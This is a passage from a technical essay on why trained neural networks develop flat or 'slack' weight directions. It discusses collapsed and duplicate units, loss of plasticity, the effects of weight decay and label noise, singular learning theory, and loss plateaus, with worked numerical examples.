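Geiger and colleagues compare training to packing particles. As a packing gets denser, the particles eventually can no longer avoid touching, and the packing jams into a solid. The weights correspond to the particles' positions, and each unsatisfied example corresponds to a contact between two particles. Each unsatisfied example adds a rank-1 matrix to the main part of the Hessian, so with N weights and U unsatisfied examples, at least N − U directions get no curvature from this part. The Hessian's second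 part shrinks to zero along with the loss.

This sharpens the earlier counting argument, in which k examples constrain at most k directions. Under hinge loss, only the unsatisfied examples count.

Geiger and colleagues tested the idea by training networks of about 8,000 weights on varying numbers of random examples. Training satisfied every example when there were fewer than about 2.8 per weight. Above about 2.9, it couldn't, and the number of unsatisfied examples jumped from zero to about 0.75 per weight. Only these unsatisfied examples, about a quarter of the total, constrained the weights at that point, and about a quarter of the weight directions had no curvature from the main part of the Hessian. When the task was to sort MNIST digits into odd and even, the number of unsatisfied examples jumped to about 0.5 per weight, leaving about half the directions without that curvature.

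The outputs of these networks were still sensitive to the weights. Geiger and colleagues also counted the independent ways in which the weights could change the output function near the training data. The count equaled the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, because each ReLU unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the output. Nearly all of the other weight directions that didn't affect the loss still changed the outputs.

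How far the weights can move without changing the loss depends on the examples that are only just satisfied. Near the transition, satisfied examples cluster close to the margin, so a fairly small movement may make some of them contribute to the loss again. The distinction is less clear with cross-entropy, because its loss never reaches exactly zero and the weights keep growing as long as training continues. The hinge loss can also work in practice. On one standard CIFAR-10 network, it gave test errors of 3.61%, 3.65% and 3.82% in three runs, against 3.72% for cross-entropy.

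### One collapsed weight frees its partners

A weight stops affecting the output when it is multiplied by another weight that has reached zero. For example, a hidden unit may contribute v · relu(w·x) to the output, where w is its vector of incoming weights and v is its outgoing weight. If v = 0, the unit contributes nothing for any input, whatever w is. If w has 100 weights, this creates 100 slack directions. The weight v isn't slack, because raising it to 0.1 adds 0.1 · relu(w·x) to the output.

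If v and w are both zero, changing either one alone has no effect. Changing them together, with v = t and w = tu for some fixed direction u, adds t² · relu(u·x) to the output. If the network already fits the data perfectly under squared error, the loss rises in proportion to t⁴, as it does at the crossing in the two-weight model.

The fourth-order rise depends on the perfect fit. Suppose the output is too low by 0.1 on an example where relu(u·x) is 1. The loss there is (0.1 − t²)², which falls from 0.01 to 0.0081 as t goes from 0 to 0.1. The collapsed unit is then at a saddle, and a small change to its weights is enough to make them start growing again.

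Shirodkar found collapsed units in some trained networks and none in others. In the small vision transformers trained from scratch, the average number of dead directions in the measured block ranged from 2 to 100, depending on the activation function and the strength of weight decay. A pretrained vision model, DINOv2, had none after fine-tuning on another image dataset. In each of its twelve blocks, the smallest hidden unit's weights were still between 44% and 73% of the median size.

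Duplicate hidden units have a similar effect. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one outgoing weight can rise as the other falls without changing the output for any input. Shifting their incoming weights by equal amounts in opposite directions does change the output, but only at second order if the outgoing weights are also equal. For example, if the activation squares its input and both units receive input a, their outputs sum to 2a². If one receives a + t and the other a − t, the sum is 2a² + 2t². At a perfect fit, the loss again rises as t⁴.

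The same reasoning applies to whole matrices. Consider two stacked linear maps with output BAx, where the output has width D. If the rank of A falls from r to r′, then r − r′ independent combinations of the hidden values that used to vary are now zero for every input. Each combination feeds into the output through D weights, so D(r − r′) directions in B stop affecting the output. For example, suppose there are three hidden units and ten outputs, and the rank falls from 3 to 1. In coordinates where the lost combinations are separate hidden units, 20 of the 30 entries of B no longer affect the output.

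In a nonlinear network, activations that lose rank on the training data can regain it on other inputs, and the unused weights then affect the output again. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay reduces this risk by pushing those weights towards zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues also treat the more realistic case where a combination of activations is small but not zero. If its typical size is σ, changing a weight applied to it by δ changes the squared error by about σ²δ². The amount the weight can move within a given loss tolerance therefore grows smoothly as σ shrinks. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the weight can move by 0.01 if σ is 1, and by 1 if σ is 0.01.

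Later layers can also reduce the rank. If they don't respond to some combination of an earlier layer's values, the weights that produce that combination have no first-order effect on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this guarantees zero curvature in the loss, but that larger changes to these weights may still affect it.

### Units that switch off or move in step

A ReLU unit can also die while its weights are large. Suppose a unit computes relu(wx + b) with w = 1 and b = −3, and all training inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum inside the ReLU is never above −2, so the unit outputs zero on every training example. The bias can rise by 2, or w can rise to 3, before any training output changes, and the outgoing weights can take any value. If the unit has 100 incoming weights, a bias and 50 outgoing weights, small changes to all 151 at once have no effect on the training loss, so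 there is no fourth-order rise here. This holds only for the training inputs, since an input of 5 would switch the unit on.

Units with a tanh activation can get stuck at a non-zero value instead. The slope of tanh at 5 is about 0.0002, so if a unit's pre-activation is around 5 or more for every input, small changes to its incoming weights barely change its output. Its outgoing weights still matter, because the unit passes a nearly constant 1 to the next layer.

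Two active units can still lose some of their independence. Bushnaq and colleagues call ReLU units *synchronized* if they switch on and off on exactly the same training examples. On each example, the ReLU either passes every input to a synchronized group through unchanged or sets them all to zero, so the weights on either side behave like two stacked linear maps. A group of s such units can have up to s² free directions, of which s come from rescaling each unit separately. Ten synchronized units can therefore have up to 100 free directions, compared with 10 from rescaling alone. The firing patterns must stay the same as the weights move, which limits both the permitted changes and their size.

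Attention heads can create free directions in a similar way. A head's attention pattern determines how much it reads from each position in the text. If two heads in the same layer have the same pattern throughout the training data, changes to the weights can shift content from one head to the other and compensate afterwards, leaving the output the same. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, this adds 2h² free directions for a pair of heads of dimension h, or 8,192 when h is 64.

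A head's attention pattern can also become nearly fixed when one position scores much higher than the others. If a head attends to two positions whose scores differ by s, the attention weight on the higher-scoring one is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and its slope is again p(1 − p). At s = 0, raising the difference by 1 moves p from 0.5 to 0.73. At s = 6.9, where p is 0.999, a shift of 1 in either direction changes p by less than 0.002. Small changes to the query and key weights that set the scores then have little effect on the output for these inputs. When the loss saturates instead, the output can still change.

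### The information-loss argument

When a unit dies or activations lose rank, the network has usually discarded some of the information that distinguishes one input from another. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* argues that this information loss is the main cause of flat solutions.

Each training example adds at most one constraint on the weights, given by the gradient of the network's output on that example with respect to the weights. If some of these gradients are linear combinations of the others, they add no new constraints, which leaves more weight directions free.

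When several inputs produce identical activations at some layer, the later layers also compute identical values for them. The output's gradients for these inputs therefore agree for every later weight and can differ only for the earlier ones. If the network has a single output and M earlier weights, these gradients span at most M + 1 dimensions, however many inputs there are. With 20 earlier weights, 100 such inputs impose at most 21 constraints instead of 100.

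ReLUs strengthen the effect because a unit that is off also blocks the gradient to the weights before it. For example, if a model outputs v · relu(wx) + c and two inputs both switch the unit off, the gradient of the output with respect to (w, v, c) is (0, 0, 1) for both. The two examples therefore impose only one constraint on the three weights, leaving two free directions instead of the one that would remain if the gradients were linearly independent.

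However, merging two inputs into the same hidden value does not by itself reduce the number of constraints on the weights. For example, suppose the model is v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) and all three weights equal 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a hidden value of 1, so they produce the same output. But their gradients with respect to (w₁, w₂, v) are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which are linearly independent, so the two examples still impose two constraints.

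The argument also holds only if the output is smooth at the point in question. The step from output gradients to the Hessian is clearest under squared error with a perfect fit, where the two have the same rank. Even then, a low rank allows a large set of equivalent solutions but doesn't guarantee one, as the crossing in the two-weight model shows.

In the replies, one commenter thought "redundant data" would describe the situation better than lost information, because some examples impose no constraint of their own. Another worried that the claim was close to circular, since saying that a function can't distinguish some inputs is nearly the same as saying that it is constant along some direction. The second objection goes slightly too far, because a network can be insensitive to inputs without being insensitive to weights, as in the example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). This also means that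 the link between the two has to be checked in each network.

In the post's experiments on networks with about 20 weights and 4 examples, the dimension of the solution set didn't seem to predict which solution training would find. A later update reported that networks with more surplus weights were less likely to reach a solution with reduced Hessian rank. The author suspected this was because less flat solutions had become more plentiful. So losing information can explain why a particular solution is flat, but these results give little reason to expect training to find it.

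### Slack that later training can't use

Whether a network can use slack directions as spare capacity for its next task depends on the gradient, which differs sharply between the mechanisms that cause slack. When a network gives the correct label a probability of p = 0.999, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score is 0.001 in size. If the label flips, the slope grows to 0.999, so weights that were slack only because the examples were well fitted start learning again immediately.

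| Source of the slack | What has stopped responding | Gradient if the targets change but the inputs don't |
|---|---|---|
| Well-fitted examples | The loss only | Returns at once |
| v = 0, w not zero | The output, to changes in w | Reaches v first, then w |
| v = 0 and w = 0 | The output, to changes in v or w alone | Zero for both |
| ReLU off on every input | The output on those inputs | Zero for all the unit's weights |
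| Two identical units | The output, to shifts between their outgoing weights | The same for both units |

The last three rows describe capacity that ordinary gradient descent can't recover. Researchers call the wider problem *loss of plasticity*, where a network that has already been trained learns new things less well than a freshly initialised one. It differs from forgetting, because performance on old tasks may stay intact.

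Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) describe frozen and cloned units as traps in weight space in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*. They prove that once units are exactly frozen or cloned, gradient steps on any mini-batch keep them that way. A frozen unit gets no gradient on its incoming weights. Cloned units receive the same signals and the same errors, so their weights change by the same amount. The result for clones extends to momentum and Adam if the clones are present when the optimiser starts, although weight decay can break some of the symmetries.

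To test this, they trained a network, enlarged it by copying its units, and continued training. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the copies stayed identical, so the larger network could still do only what the smaller one could. But this state was often unstable. In simple fully connected networks, adding noise of 1% of the gradient's size for a single step was enough for the network to start leaving it. Vision transformers also left this state after a small disturbance, though they didn't move far from it.

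Traps also seem to form without being built in. Joudaki and colleagues trained four kinds of network on a sequence of 40 image tasks with five classes each. Over the sequence, training accuracy fell and the share of dead or duplicate units rose, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. In a separate experiment with a drifting target and 5 million examples, they switched halfway from plain gradient descent to Continual Backpropagation, a method that keeps adding randomness. The rank of the activations had been falling and the loss rising, and both trends reversed after the switch.

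Joudaki and colleagues argue that the compression that helps a network generalise on one task also pushes it into these traps. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) similarly argues that a large network usually represents a simple function by leaving some units dead or duplicated, and that the optimiser can't use those units when the objective changes.

Much of the evidence on dying units comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and its training data change with its behaviour. *SingularClip* (2026) describes *dormant* neurons as ones that almost no input activates. Their gradients vanish, so their weights stagnate. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that dormant units accumulate in such agents and that resetting them helps the agents keep learning. Later work found that the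 layer with the most inputs had the largest number of dormant units, and that there were fewer when pooling reduced the number of inputs.

However, the same paper cites earlier work showing that the number of dead units is a poor guide to how much plasticity a network has lost. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) found the count somewhat more informative. Across its settings, the correlation between the share of dead units and final average accuracy was −0.51, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Settings with less than about 8% dead units reached 27–33% accuracy, while those with more than 25% reached 20% or less. The paper also found that high curvature causes some failures on its own. Another cause unrelated to slack, listed in *SingularClip*, is that adaptive optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients,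 which can be wrong for a new task.

The size of the problem also depends on how abruptly the tasks change. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that earlier research assumed abrupt switches between tasks. It found that loss of plasticity was less of an issue when the tasks changed gradually, and that blending abruptly different tasks into a gradual sequence also reduced it.

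## Why does training drift towards slack directions?

On a minimum-loss set the gradient is zero, so gradient descent on the training loss alone would stop once it got there. In practice the weights keep moving. Weight decay shrinks them at every step whether or not the loss is changing, and gradient noise keeps pushing them off the set. Both can move the weights far along directions that are already slack. It is harder to explain why either would create new slack directions, and most of the disagreement is about that.

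### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ at each step, where η is the learning rate and γ is the decay coefficient. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, the factor is 0.99995. A weight that gets no gradient from the loss therefore shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 20,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, it is at 0.7% of its original size. Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, which slows the shrinkage. If the rate falls steadily from 0.001 to zero over the 100,000 steps, the weight ends at about 8% of its original size.

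A weight that does affect the loss settles at a fraction h/(h + γ) of the value that would minimise the loss alone, where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. This is MacKay's fraction again, with γ in place of α. With γ = 0.05, a weight with curvature 1 keeps 95% of its value, one with curvature 0.05 keeps half, and one with curvature 0.0005 keeps 1%.

In the two-weight model, we can halve the earlier loss to (ab − 1)²/2, which simplifies the gradients. The loss keeps the product ab near 1, while weight decay shrinks the difference a² − b² by a factor of e about every 10,000 steps. The weights therefore slide along the hyperbola until a = b. Their final product is 0.95 because the decay also pulls it slightly below its target. The model has one slack direction both at the start of this slide and at the end.

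The number can change when the target is weak. If the target is t instead of 1, the loss and the decay together are equivalent to a single penalised loss,

(ab − t)²/2 + γ(a² + b²)/2.

Its curvatures at the origin are γ + t and γ − t. When t is smaller than γ, both are positive and the origin is the minimum, so both weights decay to zero and the unit collapses. Losing the pattern raises the training loss by t²/2, which is less than 0.00125 here. Something similar seems to happen in larger models. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier papers in which weight decay pushes linear networks towards low rank, and others that extend the result to deep networks.

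One objection is that weight decay removes slack instead of producing it. The penalty adds curvature in every direction, so any zero eigenvalue of the loss Hessian becomes positive once the penalty is included. In the two-weight model, the previously flat direction has a curvature of 0.1 at the final point.

This is true of the penalised loss, but slack as defined here depends on the training loss, which is the part that contains the data. The penalty picks out a point on the curve ab = 0.95, but moving along the curve still leaves the training loss unchanged. For an unused weight, the penalty adds curvature of exactly γ, which depends on the optimiser's settings and not on the examples. Some directions also stay flat with the penalty included. In an attention head of dimension 64, rotating the query and key matrices together changes neither the output nor the sum of squared weights, so weight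 decay does not affect 2,016 of the head's 4,096 symmetry directions.

### Label noise lowers the curvature

Now remove the weight decay and add noise to the labels. Suppose the two-weight model has one example with input 1 and label 1, and at each step the label is off by +0.5 or −0.5 at random. Let r be the residual, which is the output minus the noisy label. One gradient step gives

a′ = a − ηrb and b′ = b − ηra.

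Squaring both and subtracting, the terms in ηrab cancel, which leaves

a′² − b′² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²).

The difference shrinks whether r is positive or negative. Near the valley floor, r² averages about 0.25, so with a learning rate of 0.02, each step reduces the difference by about 0.01%. The table's values start from (2, 0.5) and leave out the small fluctuations of the product around 1.

| Steps | a | b | a² − b² | Curvature across the valley | Flat directions |
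|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.38 | 0.72 | 1.38 | 2.43 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 2.00 | 1 |

The curvature across the valley is a² + b², and it falls to 2, its minimum on the hyperbola. The Hessian has rank 1 throughout and the LLC stays at 1/2. Label noise has moved the weights to the widest part of the valley without adding a flat direction. With exact labels, r would go to zero and the weights would stop wherever they first reached the valley floor.

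Noise in training pushes the weights towards the wider parts of any valley whose width varies along its length. Let y be the position along the valley floor and x the distance from it, and let the loss be h(y)x²/2. The slope in the y direction is then h′(y)x²/2. Noise makes x fluctuate around zero, so the average of x² is positive, and this produces a small steady push towards places where the curvature h is lower. The average of x² is proportional to the learning rate η, and each step multiplies the push by η, so the speed of the drift is proportional to η². Halving the learning rate therefore makes the weights take four times as many steps to drift the same distance.

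Blanc and colleagues first analysed this effect in 2020. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), Li, Wang and Arora say that this analysis holds for only about η^(−1.6) steps, where η is the learning rate, and that the weights hardly move in that time if η is small. Li and colleagues extended the theory to noise of any shape and to η^(−2) steps, which is long enough for the weights to move substantially. For a learning rate of 0.01, η^(−1.6) is about 1,600 steps and η^(−2) is 10,000.

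Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with label noise gets close to a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty. For small learning rates, the penalty is

(ησ²/B) · ¼ · (sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues),

where σ is the size of the label noise and B is the batch size. In the two-weight model, this has exactly the form of weight decay, with a coefficient γ of ησ²/2. For the numbers in the table that is 0.0025. At larger learning rates the penalty on each eigenvalue rises faster than the eigenvalue itself, so the largest ones come down most.

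Ordinary mini-batch noise has a weaker effect. If the network fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, so every batch has zero gradient too. Damian and colleagues point out that mini-batch SGD started at such a minimum stays there, even if that solution generalises badly. With cross-entropy loss the fit is never exact, so some noise remains, but it shrinks as the fit improves.

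Li and colleagues assume that the Hessian has the same rank everywhere on the minimum-loss set, so their theory can describe weights moving from a less degenerate point to a more degenerate one only as an approach to a limit. Their main application has such a limit. It is a linear model with d coefficients, each written as the difference of two squared weights, where only k of the true coefficients are non-zero. Label noise drives the model towards a small weighted sum of absolute coefficients, which pushes most of them towards zero. This recovers the true coefficients from on the order of k ln d examples, whereas plain gradient descent from a large initialisation needs at least on the order of d. Once both of a coefficient's weights are zero, they have no first-order effect on the output. If k is smaller than the number of examples, the Hessian's rank can therefore be lower at the sparse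 solution than it was on the way there.

### Noise that pulls weights onto zero

A different effect of noise can reduce the number of directions that affect the loss, even when that makes the fit worse. A fully collapsed hidden unit gets no gradient and therefore no noise. When a unit is close to collapse, its noise is roughly proportional to the size of its weights.

Multiplicative noise of this kind shrinks weights. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the weight's expected size grows. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 100 steps with 50 of each, it has about 0.5% of its original size. The average grows because of a few runs with unusually many 1.5 steps, while the weight shrinks in nearly all the others.

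Chen and colleagues call this *stochastic collapse*. In the continuous version, a weight grows at rate μ, with noise of strength ζ times its own size. The logarithm of the weight then drifts at rate μ − ζ²/2, so the weight goes to zero when ζ² exceeds 2μ. They tested this on the loss (θ² − μ)²/4, which has minima at θ = ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. In simulations, the weight stayed around the two minima when the noise was weak, but collapsed to zero once ζ passed √(2μ).

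One analysis of a two-layer linear network learning from a linear teacher shows which patterns in the data survive training. The weights for a pattern of strength s grow at rate s while they are small, but they collapse if the learning rate times the noise variance is more than 2s. Suppose this product is 0.4 at a learning rate of 0.1, so that patterns weaker than 0.2 collapse. For a pattern of strength 0.1, the learned strength typically falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 500 steps. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, the threshold drops to 0.02 and the pattern starts to grow back, but it typically takes another 6,250 steps to return to its earlier learned strength, so a run that ends sooner never learns it.

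The two-weight model with label noise has the same kind of threshold. For small a and b and a target of t, collapse happens when ησ² is greater than 2t. With the settings in the table, collapse happens for targets below 0.0025, the same threshold at which a decay coefficient of 0.0025 would remove the pattern. The target of 1 was 400 times this threshold, so the noise could only move the weights along the valley.

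Collapse doesn't always produce slack, though. The collapsed weight sits at a local maximum of the loss along that direction, and only noise keeps it there. The direction counts as slack only if the tolerance is larger than the amount by which the lost pattern reduced the loss. It may also stop being slack when the learning rate drops.

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in real networks by training two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with GELU units in place of ReLU. Several layers ended up with large clusters of units whose incoming and outgoing weights were nearly identical. They counted the independent units, leaving out any whose weights were below 10% of the layer's largest and counting any pair that differed by less than 10% as one. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. Batch size had no such simple effect. This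 fits poorly with a theory in which the ratio of learning rate to batch size sets the noise.

In another experiment, training loss and test accuracy had both levelled off after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The longer the networks stayed at that rate before a drop to 0.01, the fewer independent units they had and the higher their final test accuracy, averaged over eight repeats. So the networks kept simplifying late in training, while the loss curve looked flat. This fits stochastic collapse well, although counting units can't distinguish the pull of the noise from other causes of shrinkage.

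### The Bayesian account

Singular learning theory explains the preference for degenerate solutions without following the path of training at all. It starts from the ordinary Bayesian posterior, which is proportional to exp(−nL) for n examples. A region's total probability depends on how low its loss is and on how much volume it has near that loss. The settings that matter are within about 1/n of the region's lowest loss, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^LLC. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the *free energy*,

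n × L + LLC × log n.

The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) compares the free energy formula with the older Bayesian information criterion, which uses half the number of weights instead of the LLC. The two formulas agree for a minimum that is curved in every direction.

Suppose one region has an LLC of 50 and another has an LLC of 40, but the second has a loss that is 0.01 higher. With 1,000 examples, the lower LLC counts for 69 units in the second region's favor and the higher loss counts for 10 against it, so the second region has far more probability. With 60,000 examples, the figures are 110 and 600, so the first region has far more. The two are equally probable at about 9,100 examples. If the losses are equal, the more degenerate region has more probability at any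 n large enough for the formula to hold.

Here n is the number of examples, not training steps. The formula describes where a learner that had fully explored the weights would probably be, but not how fast a network with a fixed dataset would get there. Using it to explain drift requires assuming that the weights SGD reaches are distributed roughly like the posterior.

Erdil accepts something close to that assumption in *My impression of singular learning theory* and asks what the theory adds to a simpler argument. Computers store weights with finite precision, so we can count how many settings of the weights produce each function. Simple functions have more settings because they leave more of the weights free. If SGD is less likely to visit settings with higher loss, it will usually end at a simple function with low loss. Erdil argues that this is enough to explain why large networks generalise,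 so singularities aren't needed.

A commenter answered with the two-weight model with target 0. Every point on the two axes computes the same function, so counting settings per function can't distinguish the crossing from the other points, whereas singular learning theory favours the crossing. Erdil replied that counting gives the same answer if nearly equal functions are grouped together, because far more settings near the crossing compute a function close to zero. Erdil agreed that the theory has extra content in the limit of infinite data, but couldn't see any new prediction about neural networks that follows from it. For example, if smoothness at very small scales were essential, storing a network's weights at lower precision should make it generalise worse.

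Erdil's argument about how far a network generalises is hard to fault. But drift concerns which weights training reaches as well as which function they compute, and the commenter has a point about the weights. Training always stops slightly off the minimum, and a smaller a reduces the effect of an error in b. An error of 0.1 in b gives an output of 0.1x if a is 1, but only 0.01x if a is 0.1.

The simpler argument has its own weakness, because it assumes that gradient noise is the same everywhere. Real gradient noise varies with direction and position. Huang and Deng (2026) note in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that with noise that varies, training needn't settle into a distribution of the form exp(−nL). Erdil used the constant-noise assumption to predict the best learning rate for a language model with a billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens in batches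 of a million. The formula gave about 100,000, but real learning rates are well below 1. Erdil concluded that something important was missing. The same problem affects any version of the Bayesian account that treats SGD as a posterior sampler.

### Does SGD sample like a posterior?

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* tests this on loss functions with one or two weights and noisy labels, comparing the endpoints of many SGD runs with the exact posterior. The results depend on whether any ordinary curved direction remains.

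In one test, the loss had a sharp quadratic minimum and a flatter degenerate one, with a barrier between them. At a high enough learning rate, SGD runs escaped from the sharp minimum at a steady rate until nearly all were in the degenerate one, as the posterior predicts. When both minima were degenerate, one more than the other, no run crossed, even though the posterior moved to the more degenerate minimum as the number of examples grew.

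The tests with two weights had no barrier. The minima formed a line leading to one point that was more degenerate than the rest. If the loss had ordinary curvature across the line, the runs zigzagged along it towards that point, slowing down as they got closer. If the loss was flat to second order in both directions, the runs stuck to the line, and their distance from the most degenerate point didn't change.

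The label-noise formula explains both outcomes. It holds for any target, including 0. If the two-weight model has target 0 and starts at (1, 0), the gradient for b is ra, so label noise moves b away from zero. The difference a² − b² then shrinks as before, and the weights drift along the axis to the crossing. A commenter on Erdil's post had doubted that SGD had any mechanism for reaching such points, but in this model it does. If the output is ab²x instead of abx, the gradients for a and b are rb² and 2rab. Both are zero on the axis where b = 0, regardless of the label noise, so the weights can't move, even though a short path of constant loss leads to the crossing.

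More generally, the post shows that for models of this type the gradient noise near a minimum is proportional to the Hessian. The noise disappears in exactly the flat directions, so SGD depends on the remaining curved directions to move, a restriction that a posterior doesn't have. According to the post, models with one or two weights are very different from neural networks, and language models aren't usually trained until they reach a minimum. A large network almost always has some curved directions left, so it is less likely to get completely stuck than the models in these examples, but individual units still could.

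The choice of optimiser also matters, although the free energy has no term for it. Saghir and colleagues compared SGD with natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information and so takes larger steps in directions where the predictions respond weakly to the weights. On small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, natural gradient descent ended with a higher estimated LLC and a larger sum of Hessian eigenvalues than SGD. Smoothing the Fisher matrix, which makes the method more like SGD, lowered the LLC. In another test, they trained a network with SGD until the LLC stabilised, then continued with each method from the same weights. The estimated LLC often rose under natural gradient descent while staying level or rising more slowly under SGD. Greatly increasing SGD's learning rate didn't raise the estimate.

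These sampling estimates use the checkpoint's own loss as the baseline, so they have the problems Cai found with that choice. The size of a single estimate probably means little, but a consistent difference between two optimisers is more informative. In the same runs, the LLC levelled off while the sum of eigenvalues kept falling, so in real networks too, curvature can change without a matching change in the count of directions. The fall in curvature could equally come from cross-entropy saturating on well-fitted examples.

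### Low fluctuation instead of low curvature

The result that label noise lowers curvature may also not hold in general. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) argue that SGD minimises the fluctuation of its gradients, which is equivalent to minimising curvature only in special cases. Their theory adds a penalty to the loss equal to η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. The two-weight model has a single output, so this penalty is proportional to a² + b² on the minimum-loss set and the earlier derivation still holds. Gradient fluctuation and curvature can differ when a model has several outputs.

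A two-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs can copy each input to its matching output through a separate hidden unit, with incoming weight p and outgoing weight 1/p. The gradient noise for a unit's outgoing weights is proportional to p² times the total label noise, because the unit can connect to both outputs. The gradient noise for its incoming weights is proportional to 1/p² times the label noise of only its matching output. If that output has very clean labels, a small p reduces the total gradient noise.

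When both outputs are equally noisy, the fluctuation is lowest when every p equals 1. This is the flattest possible solution, and its Hessian eigenvalues sum to 8. If the second output's noise is ten times the first's, the first unit ends with weights of about 0.37 and 2.67, and the sum is 18.7. At a hundred times the noise, the sum is 146, and it keeps growing without limit as the noise ratio increases.

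Xu and colleagues prove that, in deep linear networks, SGD ends at the flattest solution only if the label noise is equal in all output directions. In experiments with multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers, more uneven label noise also led to sharper solutions. The sharpening stopped when they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, so it differs from the edge of stability, where curvature rises even without noise. They conjecture that uneven label noise might matter for language models, because words like "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. The theory covers only small learning rates and doesn't describe how training reaches its final solution.

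This is strong evidence against treating SGD as a method for finding flat solutions, but much weaker evidence about slack. The small copying network has eight weights. Its sharp solutions and its flattest one all belong to the same minimum-loss set, so each has four flat directions. They differ in how steeply the loss rises in the other four.

### Valleys chosen early

These mechanisms all move the weights within a connected region of low loss. Noise can also carry the weights from one such valley to another, but this may stop before the late phase begins. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on MNIST and saved checkpoints along the way. They then continued training from each checkpoint with full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise and so descends into whichever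 valley the checkpoint was in.

Later checkpoints led to flatter valleys, up to a point. After that, every continuation ended at nearly the same solution, judging by which test images it got wrong, because the SGD run had already settled into one valley. At most settings, this happened by the time training accuracy reached 100%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches delayed it, and those runs also ended in flatter valleys. The explanation is again that the noise is proportional to curvature, so it weakens as training reaches flatter ground, while the barriers between valleys grow.

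Flatness also rose during the noise-free continuations, so noise did not cause all of the measured flattening. Yang and colleagues attribute some of this rise to ReLU networks rescaling their layers without changing the function. The rescaling affected all the continuations similarly, so the comparison between early and late checkpoints should still hold for these networks.

Chen and colleagues saw networks lose independent units late in training, which is compatible with an early commitment to one valley. Two networks can misclassify the same test images even if an idle unit's weights have shrunk to zero in one of them. The late phase would then have little influence on which solution the network reaches, but would still change how many weights that solution uses.

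## Which loss plateaus are signs of slack?

The image classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained were still losing independent units after the loss had levelled off. But a flat loss curve alone is poor evidence that a network is losing units, because a *plateau*, any stretch of training in which the loss barely changes, can have several causes. The weights may not yet be using a direction that will soon lower the loss a great deal, or they may be making progress that doesn't show in the curve.

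### Waiting at a saddle

Take the two-weight model with target s and the halved loss (ab − s)²/2, and start with a and b small and equal. If the steps are very small, a changes at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). The product u = ab therefore follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

One unit of time is 1/η steps, or 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. While u is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, but it starts so close to zero that the loss hardly changes at first. Starting from u = 0.001, the product reaches half its target after about 1.3 time units if s = 3 and about 3.5 if s = 1.

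Suppose a linear network learns both patterns at once, with a separate pair of weights for each. The loss starts at about 5. Learning the stronger pattern brings it down to about 0.5, where it stays until the network learns the weaker one. Smaller starting weights make this plateau longer. Starting from u = 0.000001, the network has half-learned the stronger pattern at time 2.5 and the weaker one at time 6.9, and the loss stays between 0.50 and 0.48 from time 3.5 to time 5. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that deep linear networks have long plateaus and sudden drops of this kind, much like those in simulations of nonlinear networks.

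During the second plateau, the weaker pattern's two weights are close to the saddle at the origin, so a test that moves them only slightly could miss that the loss depends on them. Moving both from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.01, while moving both to 1 removes the remaining 0.5.

### From saddle to saddle

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extend this picture beyond linear networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They measure a network's complexity by its *effective width*, the smallest number of units that could compute its current function. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

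Their explanation has three parts. First, for every zero-gradient point of a network with h units, a wider network has zero-gradient points where it computes the same function, with the extra units at zero or redundant. These points are usually saddles in the wider network. Second, gradient descent with very small steps preserves certain relations between units, such as two units having equal weights. A network in which all but h + 1 units are redundant therefore keeps an effective width of at most h + 1. Third, when training leaves a saddle of width h, the weights often stay close to a set where the effective width is at most h + 1, because one pattern or unit grows much faster than the others. The network then approaches the best solution with h + 1 units, which is the next saddle, and the loss goes flat again.

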